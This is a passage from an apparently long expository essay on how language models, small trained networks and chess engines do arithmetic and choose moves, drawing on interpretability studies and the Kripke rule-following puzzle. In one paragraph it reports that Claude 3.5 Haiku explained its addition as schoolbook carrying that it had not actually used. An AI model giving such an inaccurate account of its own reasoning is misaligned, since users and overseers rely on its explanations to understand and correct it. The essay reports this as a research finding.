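But a system that makes random slips will also contradict itself. Qwen2.5-7B got 83% of ordinary sums right. If its mistakes had nothing to do with the order of the numbers, it would get the first sum right and the second wrong in about 0.83 × 0.17 = 14% of pairs. It did so in 15%. For Llama 3.1 8B, which got 43% right, the same reasoning predicts 25%, and the actual figure was 27%. The accuracy figures come from a slightly different setting, so the match is only approximate. These results are therefore little evidence that order matters, since the models' ordinary error rates explain most of them.

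Repeated attempts are more informative, because a random slip shouldn't recur every time. When the program chose somewhat randomly among likely tokens, Yan and colleagues counted only failures that appeared in all ten attempts. Qwen2.5-7B failed this way on 151 of 50,000 pairs, or 0.3%. In those few cases the order does seem to have mattered.

Telling the models the rule didn't help much either. Yan and colleagues wrote three prompts that explained carrying with worked examples, and another language model judged how well the answers handled carries. Qwen2.5-7B's score fell from 74% to an average of 45%, though a few small models gained slightly from one of the prompts. When the models first had to explain addition in their own words, most scored about as well as before or better. A rule in the prompt can interfere with whatever a model normally does, but people can also stumble when they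 have to follow someone else's method for a familiar task.

### Following a rule to the end

In *Rethinking Evaluation for Principled Generalization Using a Kripkean Challenge*, Barman, Naim and Asher (2026) separate two abilities that an ordinary test does not distinguish. *Abstraction* is replacing particular values with variables to get a general formula. *Recursion* is repeatedly applying a procedure to its own result. They tested ten models with public weights and switched off the long reasoning mode of the Qwen models.

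The abstraction test used 214 pairs of school problems. In one, Janet gets 16 eggs a day, eats three, bakes with four and sells the rest at $2 each. The model has to produce the formula (*a* − *b* − *c*)*d*, then use it to find the income of a laboratory that makes 347 ceramic blanks, keeps back 89 and 53, and sells the rest at $17 each. The answer is 205 × $17 = $3,485.

Two models that look equally good on ordinary problems differed considerably when they had to use their own formulas. Qwen3-32B and Qwen3-8B solved 91.6% and 90.2% of the second problems directly, but 86.9% and 72.0% using their formulas. With numbers of up to 13 digits, these scores fell to 43.5% and 30.4%.

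In the 191 cases where Qwen3-32B wrote a correct formula, it reached the right answer 181 times with the original numbers but only 90 times with the large numbers. This is some evidence that it had the general rule but couldn't carry it out with the large numbers, although most people would also fail at arithmetic with 13-digit numbers if they had little room for working.

In the test of recursion, the models had to add two numbers by following a given rule. At each step, they had to add the last digits and the carry, put the resulting digit at the front of the answer, remove the last digits, and write down the state of the sum, repeating until nothing was left. As the numbers grew from 5 to 35 digits, Qwen3-32B's score fell from 90% to 39% and Llama 3.1 70B's from 82% to zero.

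Qwen3-32B's written steps are more informative than its score. Only 24 of its 90 correct five-digit sums came with a correct record of the steps. For 55900 + 40560, it removed the digits properly but wrote 0 as the result of every column, so its last line amounted to 100000, yet it then gave the right answer, 96460. Across all lengths, only 28 of its 594 correct sums matched the result of its last step.

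So the model usually didn't get its answer by following the stated rule. This doesn't show that it recognised the answer, since it could have added by some other procedure within its layers. The rule still had some use, as Qwen3-32B scored 39% with it at 35 digits, compared with 26% when it simply answered and 14% when it planned its own steps.

Barman and colleagues also trained small models on sums of known length. This makes the test of longer numbers much clearer, because people outside the company that made a commercial model cannot easily tell which lengths are new to it. After training on numbers of up to six digits, SmolLM-135M got 95% of sums in that range right, 16% with one or two more digits, and none with three or four more. We would expect this sudden failure if the model were relying on likeness to familiar sums.

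However, lining up the digits is part of the problem. Qwen3-0.6B, after training on additions with numbers of up to 20 digits, got none right with 21 or 22. Another version, with extra signals that marked each digit's place in its number but contained nothing about carrying, got 73% right at those lengths and 34% with 23 or 24 digits. Some of the first version's failure therefore came from trouble telling which digits belong in the same column, rather than from lacking a rule for addition.

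### Plus or quus

Barman and colleagues named their challenge after a puzzle that Saul Kripke found in Wittgenstein. Suppose that somebody has never added a number as large as 57. Asked for 68 + 57, they answer 125. A sceptic says that the answer should be 5, because by "plus" they have always meant *quus*:

- If both numbers are below 57, *x* quus *y* is *x* + *y*.
- Otherwise, *x* quus *y* is 5.

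Every sum the person has ever done fits quus as well as it fits addition. If someone replies that the person learned to add by counting, the sceptic can ask what the person meant by "count". The fact that they would have said 125 if asked doesn't rule out quus either. People are also inclined to make mistakes, so what someone would say doesn't determine what they ought to say.

One possible conclusion is that no finite set of answers proves which rule a system follows. A much stronger one is that nothing about an individual makes it true that they follow one rule and not another. Kripke's own solution was to appeal to the community. *Data Evolution by Wittgenstein's Rule Following* (2026) summarises his reading as the view that following a rule is a matter of public practice and shared standards of correction. *Machines of Meaning* (2024) similarly derives the standards from the social function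 of language, and treats rules as models of regularities in behaviour. Barman and colleagues reply that a community's practice can determine which answer is right without revealing what ability produces it.

The stronger conclusion doesn't help to classify machines, because it applies equally to people, pocket calculators and language models. The weaker one limits what the tests can show, but they are still useful. If a system answers 125 when asked for 68 + 57, that refutes the theory that it computes Kripke's quus, but not a theory on which its answers go wrong only above 10^30. Each test rules out particular rivals to addition, so a good tester chooses problems for which a plausible rival would give a different answer.

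Something close to quus already exists. In *Don't Train It, Write It* (2026), an AI agent wrote a procedure for addition directly into the weights of small language models. Each of ten sessions produced a model that got all 3,000 sums right in a sealed test, with 100 sums at every length from 1 to 30 digits. But according to the agent's own reports, the procedure can fail when a carry has to travel through a run of five to eight neighbouring columns in which the two digits add up to 9, as in 12345 + 87654.

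The sealed test could easily miss this. Two random digits add up to 9 one time in ten, so the chance of five such pairs in a row at a given place is 1 in 100,000. About three in four random tests of this kind would contain no such run. Someone who knew how carrying works would have tried such a run immediately.

Mohsenvand proved that the difficulty applies to any system whose steps can depend on all the earlier ones, as a language model's do when it writes out its working. For every finite set of tests, some possible system of this kind passes them all and fails on a longer problem. But if each step depends only on one column and the carry, a finite check is enough. The column reader in Sketchpad can receive only 2,446 different inputs for all its operations, and it gets every one right, so it will make no mistake in a sum of any length, provided that the ordinary program around it works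 properly. This answers the weaker conclusion, but it requires knowing how the system is built, which its answers alone don't reveal.

### Slips and missing rules

People fail tests like these too. In 1991 Scott Allen and Lee Brooks taught people an explicit rule for sorting cartoon animals into two groups, but they still made more mistakes with a new animal if it looked like an earlier one from the other group. Most adults couldn't add 20-digit numbers in their heads, and even fewer could do it with letters in place of digits, but we don't conclude that they never understood addition. Linguists, following Noam Chomsky, distinguish *competence*, what somebody knows, from *performance*, what they manage to do on a given occasion.

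Neither Yan and colleagues nor Barman and colleagues tested people on their problems. With pencil and paper, an adult would probably take a long time over dcce + dae and get it right, much as Logan's volunteers slowed down when the letters were new to them. Language models more often gave a confident wrong answer, so comparing them with people is a weaker defence of their errors than it seems.

The kind of mistake a system makes helps to show whether it was a lapse in calculation. In *AI-rithmetic*, Bie, Dick and colleagues (2026) gave several models 100 sums at each length from 1 to 100 digits and sorted the wrong answers. Two kinds of error accounted for 87.9% of the wrong answers from Claude Opus 4.1, 62.9% from GPT-5 and 92.4% from Gemini 2.5 Pro. In one, the model had shifted one of the numbers sideways before adding. In the other, which they call a *close carry* error, it carried a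 1 from a column that came to 9, or failed to carry from one that came to 10.

Both kinds of mistake suggest that the models were doing something like column addition. If they had relied only on similarity to other sums, their mistakes probably wouldn't have matched the steps of column addition so well. Errors on close carries also looked largely independent, as if the model had a fixed chance of error at each borderline column. With a 2% chance of error at each, a sum with 15 such columns would come out right 74% of the time.

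Yet these mistakes are odd for someone who is carrying. A person who knows that a column adds up to 9 has no more reason to carry than if it added up to 4. Mistakes clustered near the threshold for carrying look more like the result of roughly judging whether the column is big enough. These models may have followed the general method while estimating one of its steps. Bie and colleagues conclude that the models rely on error-prone strategies and have no reliable way to add.

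The way numbers are split into tokens also affected the results. Accuracy sometimes rose as numbers got longer, which Yan and colleagues took as a sign of pattern matching. Bie and colleagues found that GPT-5 did better when the number of digits was a multiple of three. Its tokens hold up to three digits each, so other lengths leave a shorter token at the end. A model could have a correct rule for carrying and still show this pattern.

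### The newest models

The models that leading companies released later in 2026 do much better with long numbers. Mohsenvand gave 220 problems to GPT-6.1 Sol, Claude Opus 5.5 and Gemini 4 Argon, with their reasoning set high. They got 217, 216 and 207 right. All three got every product right, up to 20 digits by 20 digits, and every sum of up to 100 digits. Their only mistakes were in sums of 300 or 1,000 digits.

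No table could supply these answers, and similarity to familiar sums explains them poorly, because two 1,000-digit numbers chosen at random have almost certainly never appeared together before. Claude Opus 5.5 got 17 of the 20 longest sums right, which an error in about one column in 6,000 would explain. On the test of longer numbers, then, these models behave like something that calculates and occasionally makes mistakes. Mohsenvand used only ordinary digits, so the results don't show how the models would do with letters.

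The same model can fail the test of longer numbers when it reasons briefly and pass it when it reasons at length. Ni (2026), in *Numeracy in Large Language Models*, tested slightly older models on a wide range of number tasks, first with numbers of familiar length and then with longer ones. GPT-5.4 fell from 76.6% to 40.2% and Claude Opus 4.6 from 82.2% to 50.0%. Gemini 3 fell from 92.5% to 63.4% when it did as little reasoning as possible. When it reasoned at length, using 21 times as many tokens, its score fell only from 86.4% to 85.0%.

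## What happens inside a neural network that adds?

A correct answer to a long sum can rule out the possibility that the network looked it up in a table of stored sums, but several other methods could have produced the same answer. Researchers with a copy of the network's weights can investigate further than psychologists can with people, because they can record every number inside the network while it adds, change some of them, and see how the answer changes.

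### Finding the part that adds

Llama 3 8B, a language model whose weights Meta has published, completes "226 − 68 =" with 158. It has a single token for each number of up to three digits, so it produces the whole answer in one forward pass, without writing any steps. Most of its eight billion weights serve other tasks, so researchers first have to find the circuit that does the arithmetic.

Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024), in *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, used *activation patching* to find which parts of the network matter to the answer. They ran the model on one problem, such as 21 + 17, and saved the output of each part. Then they ran it on 226 − 68, but replaced one part's output with the one saved from 21 + 17. If this makes 158 much less likely, or 38 much more likely, that part matters to the answer. They repeated this for each part and averaged the effects over many problems.

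The calculation relied on only a few of the model's *attention heads*, which copy information from one token's position to another. One copies the first number to the position of the equals sign, another copies the operator, and a third copies the second number. The later layers work out the answer at that position. To check that they had found the circuit, Nikankin and colleagues replaced the output of each component outside it with that component's average output over many problems, which carries no information about the current one. The circuit alone accounted for 96% of the model's performance.

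A *probe* is a simpler tool, a small classifier that researchers train to read something, such as the answer, from the numbers inside a network. A successful probe shows that the information is there, but not that the network uses it. Interventions are better evidence of what the network uses, though they can mislead too. Removing a part may have little effect if another part does the same job, and a large change can put the network in a condition that never normally occurs.

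### Adding on a clock face

The most complete account of a network that adds is in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability* (Nanda, Chan and colleagues, 2023). It studies a much smaller network, with one layer, trained on *modular addition*, in which numbers wrap around like the hours on a clock. Here they wrapped around at 113, so 100 + 20 came to 7.

The network turns each number into a position on a circle and adds by rotating. A 12-hour clock shows how this works for 8 + 7. Each hour is 30°, so 8 is at 240° and 7 is at 210°. The network represents each angle by two coordinates, its cosine (how far the point is above the centre) and its sine (how far it is to the right).

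| Number | Angle | Cosine | Sine |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 240° | −0.5 | −0.866 |
| 7 | 210° | −0.866 | −0.5 |

Two identities from school trigonometry give the coordinates of the combined angle:

- cos(*a* + *b*) = cos *a* cos *b* − sin *a* sin *b* = 0.433 − 0.433 = 0
- sin(*a* + *b*) = sin *a* cos *b* + cos *a* sin *b* = 0.75 + 0.25 = 1

The new point is one unit directly to the right of the centre, which is 3 o'clock. That is correct, since a clock shows 3 at 15 hours after midnight.

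To turn this point into an answer, the network scores every possible answer *c* by working out cos(*a* + *b*) cos *c* + sin(*a* + *b*) sin *c*. Here 3 scores 1, its neighbours 2 and 4 score 0.87, and 9, on the opposite side, scores −1. This is the same kind of arithmetic that picked L over T for the smudged letter, but here the identities guarantee that the right answer scores highest.

On a clock with 113 hours, neighbouring numbers are only about 3° apart, so the right answer would score 1 and its neighbours 0.998. The network avoids this narrow margin by using five circles. Moving from one number to the next takes 14/113 of a full turn on one circle, and 35/113, 41/113, 42/113 and 52/113 on the others. A wrong answer may score well on one circle but scores badly on others. If the five scores are added with equal weight, the right answer gets 5 and its neighbours about −2.

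Nanda and colleagues tested this explanation by altering the network. Removing any one of the five circles from the network's output made its predictions clearly worse, while removing everything except the five circles made them slightly better. They also replaced 433 of the 512 neurons (simple units) in the middle of the network with formulas made of sines and cosines, and its accuracy didn't change.

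This network calculates, though nobody would add this way on paper. One rule gives the answer to all 12,769 pairs of numbers on its clock. *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* (2024) also describes what the network learned as an algorithm. The network's answers alone would not have revealed which algorithm it learned. *Mechanistic Interpretability of Binary and Ternary Transformers* (2024) explains that Ziqian Zhong and colleagues named this method the "clock" and found that networks can learn others for the same task, including one they called the "pizza". A single network can run several at once.

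### From memory to rule, and from rule to memory

Nanda and colleagues trained the clock network on 30% of the pairs, about 3,800, and tested it on the rest. After 1,400 passes through the training examples, it had memorised their answers but did badly on the test pairs. Its accuracy on those stayed low until around the 10,000th pass, then rose quickly to nearly 100%. Researchers call this delayed jump *grokking*.

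The rule had been developing for a long time, although its appearance looks like a sudden insight. At each stage of training, Nanda and colleagues removed the five circles from the output and checked how well the network still did on its training examples. At first the network didn't use the circles, because it answered from memory. Between 1,400 and 9,400 passes, removing them hurt its performance more and more. The network was switching to the rule, although its test results had hardly changed. The memorised answers faded and the accuracy on new pairs jumped only after that.

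The training program also penalised large weights, and the clock method needs smaller weights than memorising the answers does. Without this penalty or something similar, the network never switched from memorising to the clock method.

People who practise arithmetic usually go the other way, from calculating to remembering. Logan's volunteers, for example, counted through the alphabet at first and later remembered the answers. Lumbantobing and Situngkir (2026), in *Arithmetic Pedagogy for Language Models*, found the same order in a small language model trained on arithmetic problems with every step written out in Indonesian. It first learned the procedure, then began to retrieve intermediate results without working through the steps. This network differs from the earlier one in many ways, but a likely reason for the opposite orders is that the earlier network was trained only on answers and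 had to discover a rule, while this one was trained on the steps from the start.

### A bag of heuristics

Llama 3 8B learned subtraction from ordinary text rather than from a complete course in it, and Nikankin and colleagues found a mechanism inside the model that was much less tidy than a clock. About 200 neurons in each of the 16 later layers (1.5% of each layer), or about 3,200 in total, were enough for the model to do well on a given operation.

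The researchers plotted each neuron's activity for every pair of numbers and found that many responded to a simple pattern. One neuron is active for subtractions whose result is between 150 and 180, and slightly raises the probability of the numbers in that range, so it helps with 226 − 68, which is 158. Other neurons respond when the first number is even, when the result leaves a certain remainder, or when the two numbers are equal.

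A simplified example shows how such patterns can produce an exact answer. Suppose one neuron raises the scores of results from 150 to 180, another raises those of results that end in 8, and a third raises those of results that leave a remainder of 2 when divided by 3. Of the 31 numbers in the range, only 158, 168 and 178 end in 8, and of these only 158 leaves a remainder of 2. In the real model, each neuron raises scores only slightly, and the number with the highest total becomes the answer. Nikankin and colleagues call this a "bag of heuristics".

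They matched 91% of the 3,200 neurons to at least one heuristic. This is less conclusive than it sounds, because a long list of heuristics and a fairly loose standard make matches easier to find. The list covered many ranges, remainders and patterns of digits, and a neuron counted as a match if the heuristic predicted 60% of the problems that most activated the neuron.

The removal tests are better evidence. In one, the researchers switched off all the neurons for a single heuristic. Accuracy on problems that fitted the heuristic fell by an average of 29 percentage points, from 95%, and accuracy on other problems fell less. In the other, they switched off neurons from all the heuristics that fitted a particular problem. This reduced accuracy far more than switching off the same number of neurons whose heuristics didn't fit. In another model, Pythia-6.9B, removing 25 well-chosen neurons per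 layer reduced accuracy almost to zero.

On average, more heuristic neurons applied to the problems the model got wrong than to those it got right, but their combined support for the correct answer was weaker. The mistakes therefore did not come from having too few heuristics for a problem.

Nikankin and colleagues conclude that language models do arithmetic with "neither robust algorithms nor memorization". They are surely right that the model hadn't simply memorised the answers. They used numbers up to 300, which make about 90,000 additions, far too many for 3,200 neurons to store one each.

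It is harder to say whether the model lacks an algorithm, partly because "responding to a pattern" can involve a lot of computation. The neuron for results between 150 and 180 should be active for 226 − 68, which is 158, but not for 226 − 86, which is 140, although the digits are the same. Recognising familiar digits isn't enough to distinguish the two, so the neuron and the layers before it have together done a rough subtraction.

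### Rough size and last digit

*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025), by researchers at Anthropic, describes a similar mixture in how the company's commercial model Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59. A single neuron often responds to several unrelated things, so the researchers trained a second network to imitate the model using *features*, units that are easier to interpret. They then traced which features influenced which.

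The model used two main paths at the same time. One estimated the size of the sum, combining a number near 36 with one near 60 to get something near 92. The other determined only the last digit, which is 5 when one number ends in 6 and the other in 9. The answer that fits both is 95. The last-digit path depends on a feature for "6 plus 9" that works like an entry in a table, so part of the model's addition is something like remembering that 6 + 9 is 15.

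In the companion paper, *Circuit Tracing* (2025), the researchers interfered with these paths. When they suppressed the feature for "ends in 6", the last-digit path stopped working normally but the estimate stayed mostly intact, and the model answered 98. The 9 was still right, and the 8 is the last digit of 9 + 9. But suppressing "ends in 9" produced 91, although 6 + 6 would suggest 92. The interventions therefore support the separation between the paths better than they support any exact account of how the model gets the last digit.

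*Circuit Tracing* also explains why the model needs an intermediate step. Suppose a feature is meant to detect pairs that add up to 5. It adds a contribution from the first number to a contribution from the second, and becomes active if the total is above zero. If it is active for both 1 + 4 and 2 + 3, the sum of those two totals is above zero. But 1 + 3 and 2 + 4 use the same four contributions, so at least one of their totals must also be above zero, and the feature will be active for a pair that adds up to 4 or 6. So no feature of this kind can detect a sum in one step. The model first has to detect particular combinations, such as 6 with 9, and then put them together, so it takes several steps even when the answer appears at once.

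When the researchers asked the model how it got 95, it replied that it had added the ones, carried the 1, and then added the tens. Children learn this method at school, but the model had not used it. The model had learned how to explain addition from text that people wrote, but it had learned to add because training strengthened whatever produced the right numbers, and nothing in that process required its explanation to match its calculation.

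The feature for "6 plus 9" also helped with tasks that don't look like sums. In a list of references, the model had to predict the year of volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*, which began in 1960, so the answer was 1959 + 36 = 1995. When the researchers replaced the feature with the one for "9 plus 9", the prediction changed to 1998. The model had memorised a small part of addition that it could use in many places. A memory of the sum "36 + 59 = 95" or of the reference itself would not explain the changed prediction.

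### Numbers on a helix

Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025), in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, came closest to finding Nanda and colleagues' clock in language models. They found that three mid-sized models each represent a number as a position on a *helix*, a curve that circles while moving steadily in one direction, like a coiled spring. The models' version has a circle for each of the number's remainders after division by 2, 5, 10 and 100, and a straight line for its size. The line matters because circles alone don't show which of two numbers is larger.

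To add 36 and 59 in this way, a model can add each part separately:

| Part of the helix | 36 | 59 | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Remainder after dividing by 2 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Remainder after dividing by 5 | 1 | 4 | 0 |
| Remainder after dividing by 10 | 6 | 9 | 5 |
| Remainder after dividing by 100 | 36 | 59 | 95 |
| Size | about 36 | about 59 | about 95 |

Kantamneni and Tegmark concluded that, in a model called GPT-J, layers 14 to 18 build the helix for the answer and layers 19 to 27 convert it into a number. The helix takes only nine numbers to describe, two for each circle and one for the line. Yet at some layers it fitted the network's internal state better than a standard statistical summary that used 27 numbers. This fit is good evidence that the helix is there, but less direct evidence of how the layers turn two helices into a third. The method is also unreliable, since GPT-J gets only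 80.5% of two-digit additions right, according to IAIFI, a research institute for AI and physics.

The remainder after dividing by 100 would be enough to add 36 and 59 if the model could represent it exactly. Goodfire's *A Geometric Calculator Inside a Neural Network* (2026) suggests it can't, because neighbouring numbers such as 16, 17 and 18 are very close together on such a large circle. The smaller circles help the model tell them apart, much as the last-digit path corrects the rough estimate in Claude.

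Goodfire, a company that studies the insides of neural networks, found a group of neurons in layer 18 of Llama 3.1 8B that performs these additions, with different neurons working on different circles. The model uses the same group to work out which month comes six months after August. The model converts August to 8, adds 6 to get 14, and converts 14 to February. When the researchers changed the group's output, the predicted month changed accordingly. However, they had to make the circles many times larger than normal, and they accept that their account is incomplete.

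### A circuit for each column

In *Modular Arithmetic*, Baeumel, Gurgurov and colleagues (2025) argue that language models use something closer to the schoolbook method, with separate groups of neurons for the hundreds, the tens and the ones, even when the whole number is a single token.

To test this, they copied the activity of one group of neurons from one sum to another. For example, 347 + 231 is 578 and 261 + 512 is 773. When they copied only the activity of the neurons for the ones digit from the second sum into the first, the model answered 573. The table shows how often such a swap changed only the intended digit of an addition.

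| Model | Ones | Tens | Hundreds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 51% | 33% | 68.5% |
| Llama 3 70B | 24% | 15% | 33.5% |
| OLMo 2 7B | 44% | 54% | 51.5% |

Exactly one chosen digit would rarely change by chance, so these results show that the digits are partly separate. The groups are very large, though. In Llama 3 8B, about 60% of the neurons in an average layer belonged to at least one of them.

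A bigger problem is that the main tests used only sums without carries. In such sums the columns don't affect one another, so three independent lookups would be enough. Baeumel and colleagues report that the same mechanisms handle sums with carries, but this finding comes from a supplementary experiment on one model.

Carries were a weak point in small networks trained only to add. *Understanding Addition In Transformers* (2023) describes a one-layer network that handles the digits in separate, parallel streams. *Increasing Trust in Language Models through the Reuse of Verified Circuits* (2024) notes that such a network could fail on 77778 + 22222, where a carry has to pass through every column.

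Language models that write their answers from the left seem to predict each carry by looking only one column ahead (Baeumel, van Genabith and Ostermann, *The Lookahead Limitation*, 2025). This usually works for two numbers. If the digits in the next column add up to 10 or more, there is always a carry, and if they add up to 8 or less, there never is. If they add up to 9, it depends on the column after that. Bie and colleagues found that many of the mistakes larger models make occur when the digits add up to 9.

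In *Addition in Four Movements*, Yao Yan (2025) trained probes on all 32 layers of a version of Llama 3 8B to find when each piece of information appears. The probes could first read the form of the problem, such as whether the two numbers were the same. By layer 19, they could almost perfectly detect carries and pick the total from ten neighbouring numbers. They could read the separate digits reliably only in the last few layers, and the correct answer first became the model's top choice somewhere between layers 23 and 31.

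Yan takes this sequence as support for internal computation over memorisation. It counts against a simple lookup, but it doesn't show that the model carries. The sum of 36 and 59 ends in 5, which is less than the 6 in 36, so the ones column must have produced a carry. A probe could therefore recover the carry from the last digits, even if the model never used it.

### Symbols, words and code

If a model has a method for adding, we expect it to use the same one for "36 + 59", a word problem about apples and a line of computer code. In *Are Arithmetic Heuristic Neurons Form-Invariant?*, Naganna, Sijan and Kalita (2026) tested this in three Llama models. They identified the neurons that mattered most for each format, then kept only those that appeared in all three lists.

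Keeping 100 to 500 of these shared neurons per layer preserved nearly all of the model's performance on addition and subtraction, as long as the earlier layers and the attention heads still worked normally. Removing the shared neurons severely reduced performance, while removing the same number of random neurons had little effect.

The researchers then took problems that a model solved in one format but not in another, and copied the activity of the shared neurons from the successful attempt into the failed one. Doing this for about 50 neurons per layer corrected more than 97% of the failed additions and subtractions and 80% to 85% of the failed multiplications. Copying the activity of random neurons corrected almost none.

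Naganna and colleagues conclude that the failures come from how active the shared neurons are, rather than from the model using a different circuit. The repairs are weaker evidence for this than the figures suggest. By the later layers of the successful attempt, the model has already worked out much of the answer, so copying that activity may just transfer the answer to the failed attempt. The repairs do show that the neurons carry answers in a form that works in all three formats.

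The same neurons take part whether a problem comes in symbols, words or code, but they don't always respond to the same patterns. Only 30.6% of the shared neurons matched exactly the same types of heuristic in every format, although the types usually overlapped.

This could help explain why models that add well fail when letters replace the digits. They may have mechanisms for addition that the unfamiliar symbols don't activate properly. None of these studies tested that directly.

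### An algorithm or a substitute for one?

Researchers still don't agree on how language models add, and *Disentangling Mathematical Reasoning in LLMs* (2026) says that a unified understanding "remains open". But the accounts conflict less than their titles suggest. Nikankin and colleagues found heuristics in GPT-J, the same model in which Kantamneni and Tegmark found a helix. A neuron that responds to sums ending in 5 looks like a heuristic when studied alone, but like part of a circle when studied with the neurons for other endings. Both descriptions can be correct, as with Marr's levels.

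*Circuit Tracing* makes this connection too, though it also found features that circles don't describe, such as one for numbers beginning with 95. The circuits for separate columns are harder to reconcile with the helix, which has no part for the tens digit alone. The tens digit was the hardest to change separately in both Llama models, which fits the helix better, but it was the easiest in OLMo.

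The remaining dispute is partly about the word "algorithm". Nikankin and colleagues contrast heuristics with the vertical addition that children learn, while Baeumel and colleagues think that separate circuits for each digit show more structure than heuristics alone. Having many parts that work at once doesn't settle whether a network uses an algorithm, since mathematicians have exact methods that add remainders in parallel, and the clock network adds on five circles at once. Perfect accuracy wouldn't settle it either, because a complete table of answers is also perfectly accurate.

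A better test is whether the parts combine in a way that guarantees the right answer. Suppose a model has the correct last digit of a sum and an estimate less than 5 away from the true total. Numbers ending in that digit are 10 apart, so the one nearest the estimate must be correct. With an estimate of 92 and a last digit of 5, the answer has to be 95. If the estimate were 89, the nearest number ending in 5 would be 85, and the model would be wrong by 10. Combining a rough estimate with a memorised digit can therefore be as exact as carrying, as long as the estimate is close enough.

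That condition is easy to meet for two-digit numbers but almost impossible for 20-digit ones, because the estimate would have to be within 5 of a total that may exceed 10^20. Column addition avoids this problem by using the same 200 facts for every column. The two paths in Claude 3.5 Haiku could therefore amount to an algorithm for small sums, but not a rule that covers every sum.

Llama 3 8B seems to lack even the limited guarantee. Its heuristics usually give the right answer the most support, but it makes mistakes when that support is too weak. I think "a substitute for an algorithm" is the fairer description of what these models do in a single forward pass, though the substitute does real arithmetic. People doing column addition also rely on remembered facts, but they combine them using a step they can repeat for any number of columns, while a forward pass has a fixed number of layers.

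## Do chess and Go networks see the right move or work it out?

A language model that adds in one forward pass has only a fixed number of layers to do it in. The strongest chess and Go programs built on neural networks avoid this limit by splitting the work. A network judges positions and suggests moves, and an ordinary program calls it repeatedly to explore what might happen next. Roughly, the network recognises and the program calculates, but training feeds the results of this exploration back into the network, and researchers have found something like calculation inside it.

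### Judging a position and searching from it

Dominik Klein (2022), in *Neural Networks for Chess*, uses a well-known sacrifice to explain why a player needs both to judge positions and to calculate moves. White's bishop takes a pawn next to the black king, the king takes the bishop, and a white knight gives check. Before the sacrifice, the forces look equal, with perhaps a little more space for White. A player has to follow the moves to find that White either checkmates or wins material, whatever Black does. But players can rarely follow the moves to the end of the game, so they have to stop somewhere and judge the position they have reached.

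It is hard to tell from a move alone whether the player saw it or worked it out. When the computer Deep Blue beat Garry Kasparov in 1997, it passed up a chance to win a pawn and put its pieces on better squares instead. Kasparov hinted that a person must have chosen the move. He later accepted that he was wrong, and Klein notes that even ordinary chess programs from 1997 could find the move.

For a long time, programs were good at searching through moves but bad at evaluating positions, because people had to write the rules for evaluation. The programmer of the chess engine Shredder once asked a strong player what was wrong with one of its moves, hoping to fix the problem. The player could only answer, "Nah, you just don't play like that".

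AlphaZero, a DeepMind program described in *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (Silver, Hubert and colleagues, 2017), learned to judge positions by playing against itself. Its network takes a position and gives a probability for each legal move, which makes it a policy network. It also gives a value, an estimate of the game's result from −1 (a loss) to +1 (a win). The search then simulates many short games from the current position. At each turn it favours moves that have a high probability, have led to good values so far, and have had few visits. AlphaZero is most likely to play the moves that the search visits most.

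AlphaZero examined about 80,000 positions a second, while the leading program Stockfish examined 70 million, yet AlphaZero lost none of their 100 games. Its network let it skip most of the possible moves. The search also relied on the network in every position it looked ahead to, much as Gobet thinks grandmasters recognise patterns in the positions they imagine.

### Training a network on the results of a search

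After each game, the training program changes the network's weights to reduce this error:

(*z* − *v*)² − **π** · log **p**

Here *z* is the actual result of the game and *v* is the value that the network gave. **p** is the network's list of move probabilities, and **π** is the share of visits that the search gave to each move. (The full formula also penalises large weights.)

Suppose the network gives a sacrifice 5% and a quiet move 95%, but the search finds that the sacrifice is strong and spends 75% of its visits on it. The second part of the error is then −0.75 × log 0.05 − 0.25 × log 0.95, or about 2.26. If the network had given the moves 75% and 25%, the figure would have been 0.56, the lowest possible. Training therefore pushes the network towards the search's result. In similar positions, the network should then rate the sacrifice more highly before any search begins.

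This is a bit like what happened with Logan's volunteers, who worked out answers until they could remember them. But the volunteers had learned particular answers, and a chess network can't rely on that because nearly every game soon reaches a position that nobody has played before. The network has to learn something that carries over to new positions, which could be which positions are alike or how to do some of the search's calculation within its layers.

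### Chess without search

Ruoss, Delétang and colleagues (2024), in *Amortized Planning with Large-Scale Transformers*, tested how far a trained network could replace search. They used Stockfish to evaluate moves in positions from 10 million games, then trained networks on the resulting examples, about 15 billion in all, to predict its evaluations. To choose a move, the largest network scored each legal move in a separate forward pass and played the one with the best score. It reached a rating of 2895 against people in fast online games and solved 95.4% of a set of chess puzzles. Only 1.33% of the puzzle positions were in its training data.

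Ruoss and colleagues also compared two other programs with and without search. Leela Chess Zero, or Leela, is an open-source program modelled on AlphaZero. The ratings come from a tournament between programs, so they are not comparable with the rating of 2895.

| Program | Most probable move, one pass | Best value after each legal move | Search with 400 simulations |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaZero | 1777 | 1992 | 2470 |
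| Leela | 2292 | 2418 | 2858 |

The middle column already includes a search one move deep. A single pass through the network gives Leela much of its playing strength, but far from all of it. Leela's first and last ratings differ by 566 points, so the version with search should score about 96% against the version without it.

Newer networks have narrowed this gap only a little. In *Chessformer*, Monroe, Eilender and colleagues (2026) report a Leela network that rates 2374 with one pass and 2466 when it evaluates each legal move. Ruoss and colleagues' largest network rates 2299 on the same scale. Versions of Leela that combine this kind of network with search have won tournaments ahead of Stockfish.

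In *Beyond Search-Imitation* (August 2026), Miłosz, Duch and Grabowski trained that network further by having it play itself without any search. The best version gained only about 17 points. They avoid the term "grandmaster", which others have applied to such networks, because the ratings depend so much on the opponents. The network that was rated 2895 against people was rated 2299 against programs. Nobody has tested these networks in slow games.

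Before this extra training, the network solved 99.9% of positions with a forced checkmate in one move, 98.8% in two, 92.6% in three, 77.2% in four and 58.0% in five. Longer mates give the network more chances to go wrong because it must get every move right, but this doesn't explain the whole decline. If the position after the first move of a mate in five is about as hard as any other mate in four, the network finds that first move in about 58.0 ÷ 77.2 = 75% of cases, compared with about 94% for a mate in three. So the network finds the first move less reliably when the mate is further away. We would expect this if the network had only a limited ability to work things out, but also if long mates look less like one another than short ones do.

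Judgement can also succeed where search struggles. In a *fortress*, the weaker side arranges its pieces so that the stronger side can't break through. Looking further ahead may not help, because nothing decisive happens in any line of play. In one example from *Mastering Chess with a Transformer Model* (2024), a Leela network correctly judged a fortress to be a draw and found the only move that held it.

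### Future moves inside Leela

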